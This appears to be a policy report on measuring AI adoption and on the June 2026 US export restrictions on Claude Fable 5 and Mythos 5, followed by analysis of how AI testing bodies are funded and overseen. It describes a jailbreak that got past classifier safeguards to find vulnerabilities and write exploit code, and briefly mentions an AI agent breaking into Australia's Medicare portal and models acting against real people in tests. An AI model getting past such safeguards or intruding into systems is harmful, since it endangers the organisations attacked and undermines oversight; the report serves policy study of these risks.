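British researchers also helped to survey nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which found that 69% of the executives' firms used AI. The UK figure was 71%, according to *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), from the Japanese technology site @IT. Both percentages are much higher than most official ones, and the American results help to explain why.

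### Why workers report more use than firms

These are American estimates from 2025 and early 2026. The surveys of workers come from universities, the Federal Reserve System and polling companies.

| Source | Who it covers | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms, each counted once | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% use AI |
| Census Bureau | Firms, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% use AI |
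| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Firms, weighted by employment; executives answer | November 2025 | 78% use AI; 54% use language models |
| Real-Time Population Survey (Bick, Blandin and Deming) | Workers | November 2025 | 41% use generative AI at work |
| Hartley and colleagues | Workers | December 2025 | 36% use generative AI at work |
| Pew Research | Workers | 2025 | 21% use AI at work |
| Gallup | Workers | 2025 | 19% use AI at work |

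Some of the spread in estimates comes from whether they count firms equally or weight them by number of employees. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms but have 56% of the employees, and they are the heaviest users of AI. If 40% of these firms and 20% of smaller ones used AI, about 20% of all firms would use it, but those firms would employ about 31% of workers.

Allen thought differences like this were probably the main reason the estimates disagree. The Census Bureau's weighted figure, published a month later, suggests they matter less than he thought for the comparison with executives. Weighting raises the bureau's result from 18% to 32%, which closes 14 points of the 60-point gap with the executives' 78%.

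Differences in the questions probably explain much of the remaining gap. The executives could count robotics and self-driving vehicles as AI, which is one reason the figure for language models is so much lower. They may also know more about their company's AI use than the people who fill out the Census Bureau's form, about one in ten of whom said they didn't know whether their business used AI. But chief executives under pressure from investors may be too eager to say that their company uses it.

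Employees can also use AI without their employer knowing. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that in the bureau's supplement, 23% of firms said their workers used AI in their tasks, while 18% said the firm used it in a business function. Some firms reported business use but no worker use, so more than 5% of firms had workers using AI with no adoption by the firm itself. These figures include only the use that the person filling in the form knew about.

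Comparing surveys of firms and workers gives a rough check for AI use that the person answering for a firm didn't know about. Firms that reported AI use by their workers accounted for 41% of employment. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers said they used generative AI on the job. A firm should count if any of its workers use AI, so both figures can be right only if almost everyone at the firms that reported it uses it, which isn't plausible. Government employees and self-employed people, whom the Census Bureau leaves out, might account for some of the mismatch if they use AI unusually often. Otherwise, either businesses are missing a good deal of use or the workers' survey overstates it.

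Pew's and Gallup's results make the second explanation harder to dismiss. The Real-Time Population Survey had 2,500 to 5,000 responses a round in 2024, too many for chance to explain a 20-point gap. But chance can explain smaller changes in such surveys. Mint reported that daily use at work barely changed between August 2024 and August 2025, from 12.1% to 12.6%. Allen found that it rose by about a third when measured from November to November.

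Allen doubts that hidden use still explains much of the disagreement between firm and worker surveys, because so many executives now say their firms use AI. That argument is stronger for large companies than for small ones, which may not have formally adopted AI. In a survey for the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation, 19% of small-business workers said AI had arrived mainly through employees trying it themselves, and 11% said it had come mainly through guidance from the organisation (MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*).

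### Payments, conversation logs and downloads

Companies can observe some AI use without surveys. Ramp, which manages business expenses, tracks the share of its customers that pay for AI products. That share rose from 26% in January 2025 to 48% in February 2026, and was over half by September. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) summarised this result as "more than half of all businesses", though it covers only Ramp's customers.

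Ramp's estimate of AI use covers only businesses that use Ramp, and Goldschlag warns that without reweighting it can't show the national rate. Payment data also leave out free chatbots and employees who use their own accounts. They are still useful evidence of a change in direction, because collecting them doesn't depend on anyone filling in a form.

Developers have more detail about what people do with AI. Anthropic's first Economic Index, in 2025, analysed conversations with Claude and found that software development and writing made up about half of use. OpenAI and Microsoft researchers published similar analyses of ChatGPT and Copilot that year. But each company has data only on its own product. Someone who uses both Claude and ChatGPT appears in two datasets, and the developers may not know who employs them. The companies also decide what to publish and when to stop publishing.

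For open-weight models, officials often have little besides download counts. CAISI, whose tasks include assessing the adoption of foreign AI, reported in September 2025 that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000%, or about elevenfold, since January. The starting point was low because DeepSeek had only released its popular R1 model that month. Download counts also don't measure how many people use a model. A hosting company might serve a million people from one download, while an automated test system might download the same file every night and serve nobody. NIST reasonably treated the increase as evidence of growing adoption, but it doesn't show that eleven times as many people were using the models.

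### What nobody counts well

A yes-or-no question about whether a firm used AI in the past two weeks counts a shop that asked a chatbot one question the same as a bank that runs AI on every transaction. Other surveys suggest that most use is light. In the study by Yotzov and colleagues, executives averaged 1.5 hours a week using AI. In November 2025, 12% of workers used generative AI daily, less than a third of all those who used it at work. Allen suggests studying how many tokens people buy, since a few heavy uses such as programming could account for much of the total, and a survey of firms would hardly show that.

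When usage data is lacking, researchers sometimes estimate AI use by combining employment data with exposure, a measure of which jobs AI could help with. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* compares such predictions with what workers report. For medical secretaries and administrative assistants, the predicted rate of use was 61% and the reported rate was 16.8%, probably in part because they handle sensitive records. Laundry and dry-cleaning workers reported a rate of 49%, roughly double the prediction. In some versions, exposure explains about half the variation in use between occupations, so it is better than nothing, but officials who relied on it instead of usage data would be badly wrong about particular jobs.

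The use of agents is even harder to measure from official statistics. The Census Bureau's form now mentions virtual agents for customer service as an example, but a business can answer yes without using them. One of the few available figures comes from an August 2026 Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 graduates of its small-business programme. Among the owners who used AI, 18% used agents, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). Graduates of the programme are not typical small-business owners, so the national rate may well be lower. The figure also doesn't show how many agents each business uses or how much work each agent does.

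Private use of open-weight models leaves almost no trace after the download. Ramp has no subscription to count, and the developer has no log of the conversations. A legitimate company might report its use on a Census form, but a criminal group, whose use is what matters to a security agency, won't.

Averages also hide how much AI companies use their own models. A frontier developer adds at most one "yes" to a survey of firms, even if its agents do a large share of its research. No adoption statistic would have given any sign of agents like the one that broke into Australia's Medicare portal. Outsiders have learned about this kind of use mainly from the developers and from evaluators such as METR.

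### Are the surveys late or wrong?

The Census Bureau's fortnightly survey lags only slightly behind actual AI use, and its wording affects the results far more than the delay in publishing them. Between November 2025 and October 2026, the share of firms using AI rose by about 0.7 points a month, so a month-old result is too low by less than a point. The change of wording in November 2025 moved the result by about seven points, as much as the next eleven months of growth did.

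The weakness of the Annual Business Survey is instead its delay. Adoption as measured by the old question grew 2.7-fold in two years, and at that rate a two-year delay makes an estimate seriously wrong even if every answer is accurate. Delay is still less damaging here than in estimates of capability, which go out of date much faster.

Allen sensibly recommends the Census Bureau's survey for estimating the share of businesses using AI, and the Real-Time Population Survey for the share of workers. The executive survey gives an upper bound on how many people work somewhere with access to AI tools. Even with faster results, none of these surveys would help much in measuring how much work agents do or finding out who is running DeepSeek on a private server.

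### Attempts to improve the statistics

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the Census Bureau and two other statistical agencies to study AI's effect on work, and proposed a research hub to coordinate them. In 2026 a bipartisan group of senators asked for counts of the hires, job postings and layoffs that businesses attribute to AI. In September the Census Bureau invited comments on new questions about AI's economic effects (Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026)).

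Goldschlag supports asking about hires and layoffs but expects the answers to become less reliable over time. A company that adopted AI last month may know whether it caused a layoff, but one that has spent five years changing its software, staff and products together probably won't. He would also include AI questions in the Annual Business Survey every year and add them to the government's monthly household survey, so that officials no longer depend on academics and pollsters for figures on workers.

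His most useful proposal is for AI developers to share customer data with statistical agencies under existing privacy rules. The agencies could match the businesses that buy AI with employment records they already hold, to see which kinds of firm are buying it and what happens to their staff. If developers included records of how much each customer used, the agencies could also measure intensity of use. The proposal would not cover open-weight models that people run privately, and it depends on developers agreeing to share the data.

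The Census Bureau also planned to use the 2025 round of its Annual Integrated Economic Survey to ask businesses how much they spend on AI. Spending would be a much better guide to how heavily a business uses AI than a yes-or-no answer. But in mid-2026, the survey's latest available data were for 2023.

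## What did officials know when they restricted two models in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Officials decided in about a day, so they had to rely on existing assessments or ones that could be made in that time. Some of their evidence is still secret, but letters, company statements and press reports show a good deal of it.

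The two products are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Someone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would have something close to Mythos 5.

A jailbreak is a way past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a class of harmful behaviour.

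### What officials had before the launch

American security agencies had been dealing with this family of models since April, when Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations. The administration later approved a list of 111 more, many of them overseas. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 others, including a South Korean telecoms company that the officials suspected of having ties to China. According to a Washington Post report cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, and therefore before anyone had reported a jailbreak.

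The government had also tested Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and the company's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to Anthropic who said the government had approved the release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites another source close to the company, who made the weaker claim that officials had known the release date and had not objected.

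Officials had no agreed threshold for deciding when a model was too dangerous. The classified hacking benchmark President Trump ordered on 2 June was not due until 1 August, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the order did not define "covered frontier model". Even so, several sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the order's first test case.

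### From Amazon's report to the export controls

The evidence that set off the decision came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers found a jailbreak while testing Fable 5 after the launch. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the risk to banks. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other developers.

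It isn't clear whether Amazon acted on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

Amazon's report was fairly modest by Anthropic's account. Fable 5 had identified a number of software vulnerabilities and had written code to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Fox Business reported that these companies had found a workaround too, while Axios reported only that they had called. Six independent discoveries would be much stronger evidence of weak safeguards than one, but Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

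Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

The letter's stated reason was the risk that military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The essay also argues that using a model over the internet may not count as an export.

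Officials may have had other evidence that they did not share. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic said that officials never raised it. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that the account came from a single source. If the account was true, officials had a much better reason to act quickly than Amazon's report alone provided.

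### Two accounts of 12 June

| Point in dispute | The administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreak exposed | The full hacking abilities of the more advanced model | Minor, already known flaws that other public models could find |
| When the talks began | Officials spent hours early that day trying to persuade the company | Officials called at 1 p.m. |
| What officials asked for | Fix the problem or withdraw the model | Withdraw both models within 90 minutes |
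| What evidence they gave | Enough to show a serious problem | Verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, with no details in the first call |
| How the company responded | It refused, and dismissed the finding as isolated | It never refused to fix anything |

Both accounts of the request may be largely true. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic's fix took until late June, so withdrawing the model was the only option the company could have completed within 90 minutes. It could have been willing to repair the safeguard but still have declined to withdraw the model.

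Asking for a pause was not obviously unreasonable. A few days offline would do far less damage than a successful attack on a bank. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. But a company needs to know what the danger is to judge such a request properly.

The two sides were also comparing different things. An administration official said that other models were not national-security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos, a claim about the underlying model. Anthropic was talking about what Amazon had obtained from Fable 5. Even if Mythos 5 was well ahead of every other model, a weaker model might have been able to do everything in Amazon's demonstration.

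Anthropic later tested this and found that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit produced the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, which had been available since the previous October. These are the company's own results, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the tests.

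If Anthropic's results are right, the demonstration could not show whether the jailbreak had opened the model's full abilities. Call the demonstration $D$. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{full}\mid D)}{P(\text{narrow}\mid D)} = \frac{P(D\mid \text{full})}{P(D\mid \text{narrow})}\times\frac{P(\text{full})}{P(\text{narrow})}$$

Here "full" means the jailbreak opened everything, and "narrow" means it opened only routine tasks. Fable 5 would have produced the demonstration in either case, so the first fraction on the right is about one and the odds don't change. The demonstration therefore doesn't prove Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak was narrow, either. To find out, someone would have had to try the same technique on a task that only a Mythos-class model can do. The discovery of the jailbreak within two days of the launch is some evidence that people would find others, though Anthropic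 had said at the launch that it expected this.

### What outside security experts said

Anthropic gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. After reading it, she told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report, because the researchers had got the model to do ordinary defensive work that it was supposed to do.

On 14 June a group of security executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions. Reuters reported more than 80 signatories, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported more than 100. They wrote that Anthropic's models were "quite good" at finding flaws but "not uniquely good" (quoted in Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). They said that Chinese open-weight models were only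 months behind, so taking the best American models away from defenders was itself dangerous.

Moussouris's opinion is better evidence about this jailbreak than the letter, because the signatories were arguing mainly from their general experience of AI models, and some worked for companies that wanted access to them. Their point about defenders is still serious. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government that companies had been using Mythos to find weaknesses before attackers could, and that the restriction left them less time to do it.

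Josh Kamdjou, who runs an email security company, saw no need to restrict Mythos yet, but he did not think restrictions would always be wrong, because later models might be able to do serious harm. He said that understanding a vulnerability was a long way from using it in a successful operation.

### The terms on which access returned

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could again supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He reserved the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 remained restricted. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that he withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks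 now presented" by the models. Fable 5 was back on sale on 1 July, after about 18 days.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports user complaints about coding tasks and basic biology questions. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic's comparison is correct, the classifier probably did little to reduce the danger from this jailbreak.

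The company also agreed to give the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It promised to provide staff and computing power for government tests and to report significant jailbreaks quickly.

Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. To score the first of these, someone would have had to compare what the jailbreak made possible with what existing tools could already do, a comparison that officials apparently lacked in June.

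Soon after restricting Anthropic, officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners at first. OpenAI agreed but said it did not want this to become the long-term default (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

### Which failure does the evidence support?

The least likely explanation for the restrictions is that officials didn't know what the model could do. Agencies had worked with Anthropic on Mythos for two months and had tested Fable 5 before its release. Neither side disputes that the underlying model was unusually good at hacking. Officials were less certain how well the safeguards would hold, but a narrow jailbreak should not have surprised them.

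Other evidence also suggests that officials didn't know how Amazon's finding compared with what other models could do. On 18 June, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), asking whether other public models had the same capability and whether his department had tested them all to the same standard. Bailey's *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (2026) reports that by 13 July the government still had not officially explained what had triggered the order. Bailey argues that without a shared way to measure risk, officials can't tell a new danger from an old vulnerability that turns up in a more powerful model.

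Some of the evidence needed to compare the models was already public. In UK AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 had matched the April version of Mythos Preview on the simulated network attack, and its safeguards had also failed. The United States had not restricted GPT-5.5. Mythos 5 was newer and may have been much more capable than both, but these results were at least a reason to check before treating the problem as unique to Anthropic. The check would have been quick, since Anthropic had made a first comparison with GPT-5.5 by the evening of 12 June.

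Officials may instead have known that other models could do the same and considered it irrelevant. Several of their statements are about Anthropic's attitude, and the dispute over Mythos's customer list had already damaged trust. Better test results would not have settled an argument about whether the company was taking the government seriously.

It is harder to tell whether useful knowledge existed but never reached the people deciding. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of Commerce's export-control bureau, told a July hearing that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation" of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of CAISI, the department's testing centre. His answer doesn't establish that CAISI had examined Amazon's report by 12 June. Kessler also said the order had not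 gone through an interagency review, because this kind of letter doesn't need one.

A breakdown is plausible because Amazon's finding went to the White House and the Treasury, neither of which tests models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Sacks had already left his full-time White House post, that another senior AI adviser was about to leave, and that the National Cyber Director had clashed with Bessent.

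Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but its statement doesn't give the date of that conclusion. If CAISI had reached it about the original safeguards before 12 June, the government's own experts had evidence against an emergency order, and either that evidence didn't reach Lutnick or he gave it little weight. If CAISI did so only during the following two weeks, officials acted before their testers had a conclusion.

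## Which institutional arrangements make official estimates faster or more accurate?

When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, its own testers may have known something useful that never reached the Commerce Secretary. Better tests would not fix that kind of problem. The speed and accuracy of official estimates also depend heavily on who funds the testers, who can dismiss them, and who can read their findings.

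### Four bodies compared

According to the Associated Press, CAISI, the American testing centre, gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. Members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) noted in a funding letter that Congress had given NIST, CAISI's parent agency, $1.85 billion, so CAISI's share was about 0.5%.

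| | UK AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office | NSA (role under the June order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | about $80 million | $10 million | | |
| Power to compel access | none | none | yes, since August 2026 | none |
| Answers to | UK science and technology department | NIST and the Commerce Department; informally, a White House office | European Commission | Defense Department |
| Publication | regular test results | a few results on Chinese models since June 2026 | | benchmark is classified |

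Blank cells mark unknown values. The table omits technical staff, pay and computing power because no comparable public figures cover all four bodies, but known prices give some idea of what the two budgets can buy.

Running a standard test is cheap, but writing a harder one can cost far more. Ten attempts of 100 million tokens at a cyber range cost about $850 at the advertised price of Claude Opus 4.6. If each serious, unpublished software flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000, a test built on 20 of them would cost $1–2 million, which is 10–20% of CAISSI's annual budget but at most 2.5% of UK AISI's.

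People are probably the main expense. If a tester costs $250,000 a year including overheads (an invented figure), CAISI's whole budget would pay for 40 people and UK AISI's for 320. The real gap in testing staff is probably smaller, because UK AISI also funds outside research. Its director wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that its programmes for the wider field had attracted thousands of proposals.

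Both bodies have to compete with AI companies for staff, and many of the best candidates have worked for one of those companies.

### CAISSI in 2026

In April, the White House forced out the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. It did so after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over the same month. Barring former employees of the big developers avoids one conflict of interest, but it also rules out many of the people who know how frontier models work.

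Officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross imposed the June halt on publishing. They also had the centre take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI, the Hindustan Times reported. A White House national-security memo from the same period named security officials in its section on AI threats but left out the centre, which was still testing models internally.

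On 26 June, Republican senator Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026).

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 and the Kimi K3 results from UK AISI and CAISI, the two July exceptions to the halt, both covered Chinese models, but even that work had narrowed. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, complained in August that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although Trump's AI Action Plan had told it to study both.

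Fall resigned as CAISI director on 20 July. Khanna cited reports that the White House had ousted him, but a Commerce Department official indicated that the appointment had always been temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head.

On 3 August, five Democratic U.S. senators (2026) asked the administration which agencies evaluate models and which make decisions. They also asked whether independent experts could help with benchmarks and how a company could challenge a restriction. Ten days later, Khanna asked why officials had blocked the centre's reports.

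Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the centre's staff were informally reporting to a White House office. The centre still had no permanent director on 8 November.

### What the comparison can show

CAISI published little after June. The change came when the White House told it to stop. Its small budget doesn't explain the change, because it had the same budget when it published its DeepSeek report on 1 May.

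The change of director didn't noticeably slow its tests of public models either. The joint results on Kimi K3 came out within 11 days of the model's release, around the time Fall resigned. That is only one case, and the British may have done much of the work.

It is less clear whether a larger budget makes estimates more accurate. The two institutes separately tested GLM-5.2's hacking ability, and both found it comparable to Claude Opus 4.6's, although one institute has eight times the other's funding. But GLM-5.2 was open-weight, so neither institute needed a company's help to test it.

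UK AISI seems to have done better than CAISI with closed models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* observed that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. But Anthropic says that CAISI did test Fable 5's safeguards, so CAISI's findings may have stayed private.

Even if UK AISI is the better tester, nobody can tell from two agencies whether the reason is its money, its relationships with developers or its freedom to publish. Legal power doesn't explain it, since UK AISI has none. The EU AI Office has legal powers, but hasn't had them long enough for anyone to tell whether they help.

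### Secret questions and secret results

The risk of contamination is a good reason to keep a test's questions secret. Officials also have some reason to hide the score above which they consider a model dangerous, since a developer who knew it could tune a model to score just below. Publishing detailed results might help an attacker choose which model to use.

But outsiders can't correct a test they can't see. OpenAI could find the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they were public. If the NSA's classified benchmark has similar flaws, only people with security clearance can find them.

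An agency can keep its test questions secret and still publish its methods and results. UK AISI does this with its biology and chemistry tests, publishing the number of questions and how well human experts do. Outsiders can't check the official answers, but they can compare the scores with other evidence and ask about any that look wrong. Budd pointed out that publishing also helped American businesses avoid unsafe products, since CAISI's reports described security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models.

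In a similar dispute, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office removed its annual reports from public view, although the law requires it to post them online. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

This argument for secrecy is much stronger for weapons than for AI models already on sale, because a foreign government usually can't buy an American missile to test but can probably find a way to use an American chatbot. Secrecy makes more sense for unreleased models, or for a flaw the developer hasn't fixed yet.

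The weapons office had also lost about 74% of its staff and nearly 80% of its budget before the reports disappeared. Without the reports, outsiders will find it hard to tell how much less testing it now does. CAISSI's silence creates the same problem, because outsiders can't tell whether it is still testing but unable to publish or has stopped testing.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, wants Congress to make the centre a permanent part of NIST. That would make it harder to abolish, but the Pentagon case suggests that even an explicit legal duty to publish may not keep results public.

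### Who checks the NSA?

The director of the NSA helps set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no outsider with the expertise to catch mistakes.

The order gives the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) a part in setting the threshold, but CISA may not be able to provide much of a check. Its workforce fell from about 3,300 in January 2025 to 2,389 that December, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Ask GAO to Examine CISA Staffing Cuts*. Officials now talk of recruiting 600 people, but the administration's 2027 budget would cut nearly 900 more posts. CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director during Trump's second term, though he nominated Michael LoSapio of the software company Palantir in November,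 according to CyberScoop's *Trump picks Palantir’s LoSapio to head CISA*.

The federation proposes adding separate assessors from federally funded research and development centres, which outside organisations run for a government sponsor. Its candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure facilities and experience in cybersecurity, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

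Adding another assessor would take up time in a review limited to 30 days. The federation acknowledges this drawback but thinks it manageable because the centres already work under Defense Department contracts.

Those contracts are also a weakness of the proposal. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors. The centres would have little to fear from OpenAI if they called its model dangerous, but they might hesitate to tell their main customer that its benchmark is faulty.

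How much a second assessor helps also depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the NSA. Suppose each has a probability $m$ of missing a dangerous model, and their mistakes have a correlation of $\rho$. The chance that both miss it is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

If two assessors each miss one dangerous model in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 1% of dangerous models. With a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 5.5%, and with a correlation of 1 the second assessor adds nothing. A research centre that only reran the NSA's benchmark would probably repeat most of the benchmark's mistakes. It would help more by examining the benchmark itself or writing its own tasks. The federation wants the centres to assess the evaluation standards.

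The federation also proposes that NIST publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to covered models. In the dispute over who could use Mythos, such criteria would have given Anthropic and the government a shared basis for judging the South Korean telecoms company that officials distrusted.

### Working close to the White House

Testers who work near the president may get his attention more easily. Some people told the Associated Press that the new arrangement could give CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. The arrangement might have helped in June, when Amazon took its warning about Fable 5 to officials outside the testing centre.

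Britain's testers also have a link to the top of government. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, is the prime minister's AI adviser, according to Transformer.

The danger of putting a testing centre inside the White House is that it could get caught up in political arguments over testing. Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that officials could alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. The pressure could just as easily go the other way. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to count for more in model testing, while David Sacks, then advising the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment.

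Besides measurement, CAISI's duties already include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, according to its website. Foreign officials may reasonably wonder whether an agency with that job would publish a bad result about an American model.

Testers' closeness to the head of government may matter less than whether they can publish bad news and keep their jobs. UK AISI published an account of how models in its own tests had acted against real people and organisations, though this was embarrassing for the institute. Burns lost his job before he had time to publish anything. This comparison covers only two governments, and UK AISI may not yet have produced a result that a prime minister badly wanted to hide.

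Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national-security matter overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The director of national intelligence leads the Super Intelligence Force. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the force also includes the head of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, and reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff.

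### What happens when the deadline passes

A time limit on government testing protects developers from an agency that is slow or wants to delay a model for political reasons. It also lets their customers plan. Five U.S. senators warned that unpredictable restrictions on American models could lead companies and governments to choose Chinese ones.

But under the June order, a developer can go ahead after 30 days even if the testers haven't finished, so the review is limited to what they can do in that time.

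Suppose an agency has three teams, and a full test takes one team ten working days. In 30 calendar days, or about 21 working days, the agency can complete six tests. If companies submit eight models at once, it must skip two or do less work on each model. If one team leaves, the agency can complete only four tests. The reviews would become weaker without anyone breaking a rule, and if the results were secret, the public would not know.

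Whether developers must wait for testing to finish before releasing a model also affects who is harmed when CAISI is short of staff. A shortage does developers little harm if they can release anyway. If they had to wait, they would have a strong reason to press Congress for more testers, but a hostile government could block a model just by leaving posts empty. OpenAI has called for a stronger CAISI even without such a requirement, so developers can have other reasons to support the agency.

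As a compromise, the developer could release the model to a limited group after 30 days, and the agency could delay general release for a short, fixed period if it explained in writing what it still had to test. This would work best if the 30 days began when the testers had a working connection to the model, not when the company first offered access.

### From testers to sector regulators

Test results usually go to the developer first, because the developer can fix the problem. Beaumont reported that UK AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities this way in its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse.

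Results then go to other parts of government. UK AISI has run exercises and briefings for national-security partners and other departments. It also works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulatory regimes, according to Transformer. The briefings show that information reaches other officials, but a regulator changing a rule because of a test result would be better evidence that the information affects decisions.

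In the United States, one such arrangement is the TRAINS Taskforce, which brings together experts from across the government to test AI for national-security risks. Its members include the NSA, CISA and ten national laboratories, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. The partners named on CAISI's website are also mostly defence, energy and intelligence bodies. That list isn't exhaustive, but it includes no agencies that regulate medicines or banks.

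Another route is Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House launched in July. The Commerce Department takes part, but CAISI was not among the agencies named, according to a CNBC report cited in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026). CAISI could still pass on its findings through Commerce, but that adds a step.

Some findings will not reach people without security clearance. Under the June order, the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. A sector regulator may struggle to use a classified result if few of its staff have clearance, and it couldn't share the details with the companies it supervises.

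Other findings may reach regulators in a form they can't use. To decide what hospitals should do, a hospital regulator needs to know which medical devices or record systems are exposed and whether a fix exists. It can't tell that from a report that a model has a 14-hour time horizon on hacking tasks. Somebody who understands both the test and the hospital has to work it out, and no agency clearly has that job. Banks are probably better served, because the Treasury leads the clearinghouse and has been dealing with the risk to banks since Mythos Preview came out.

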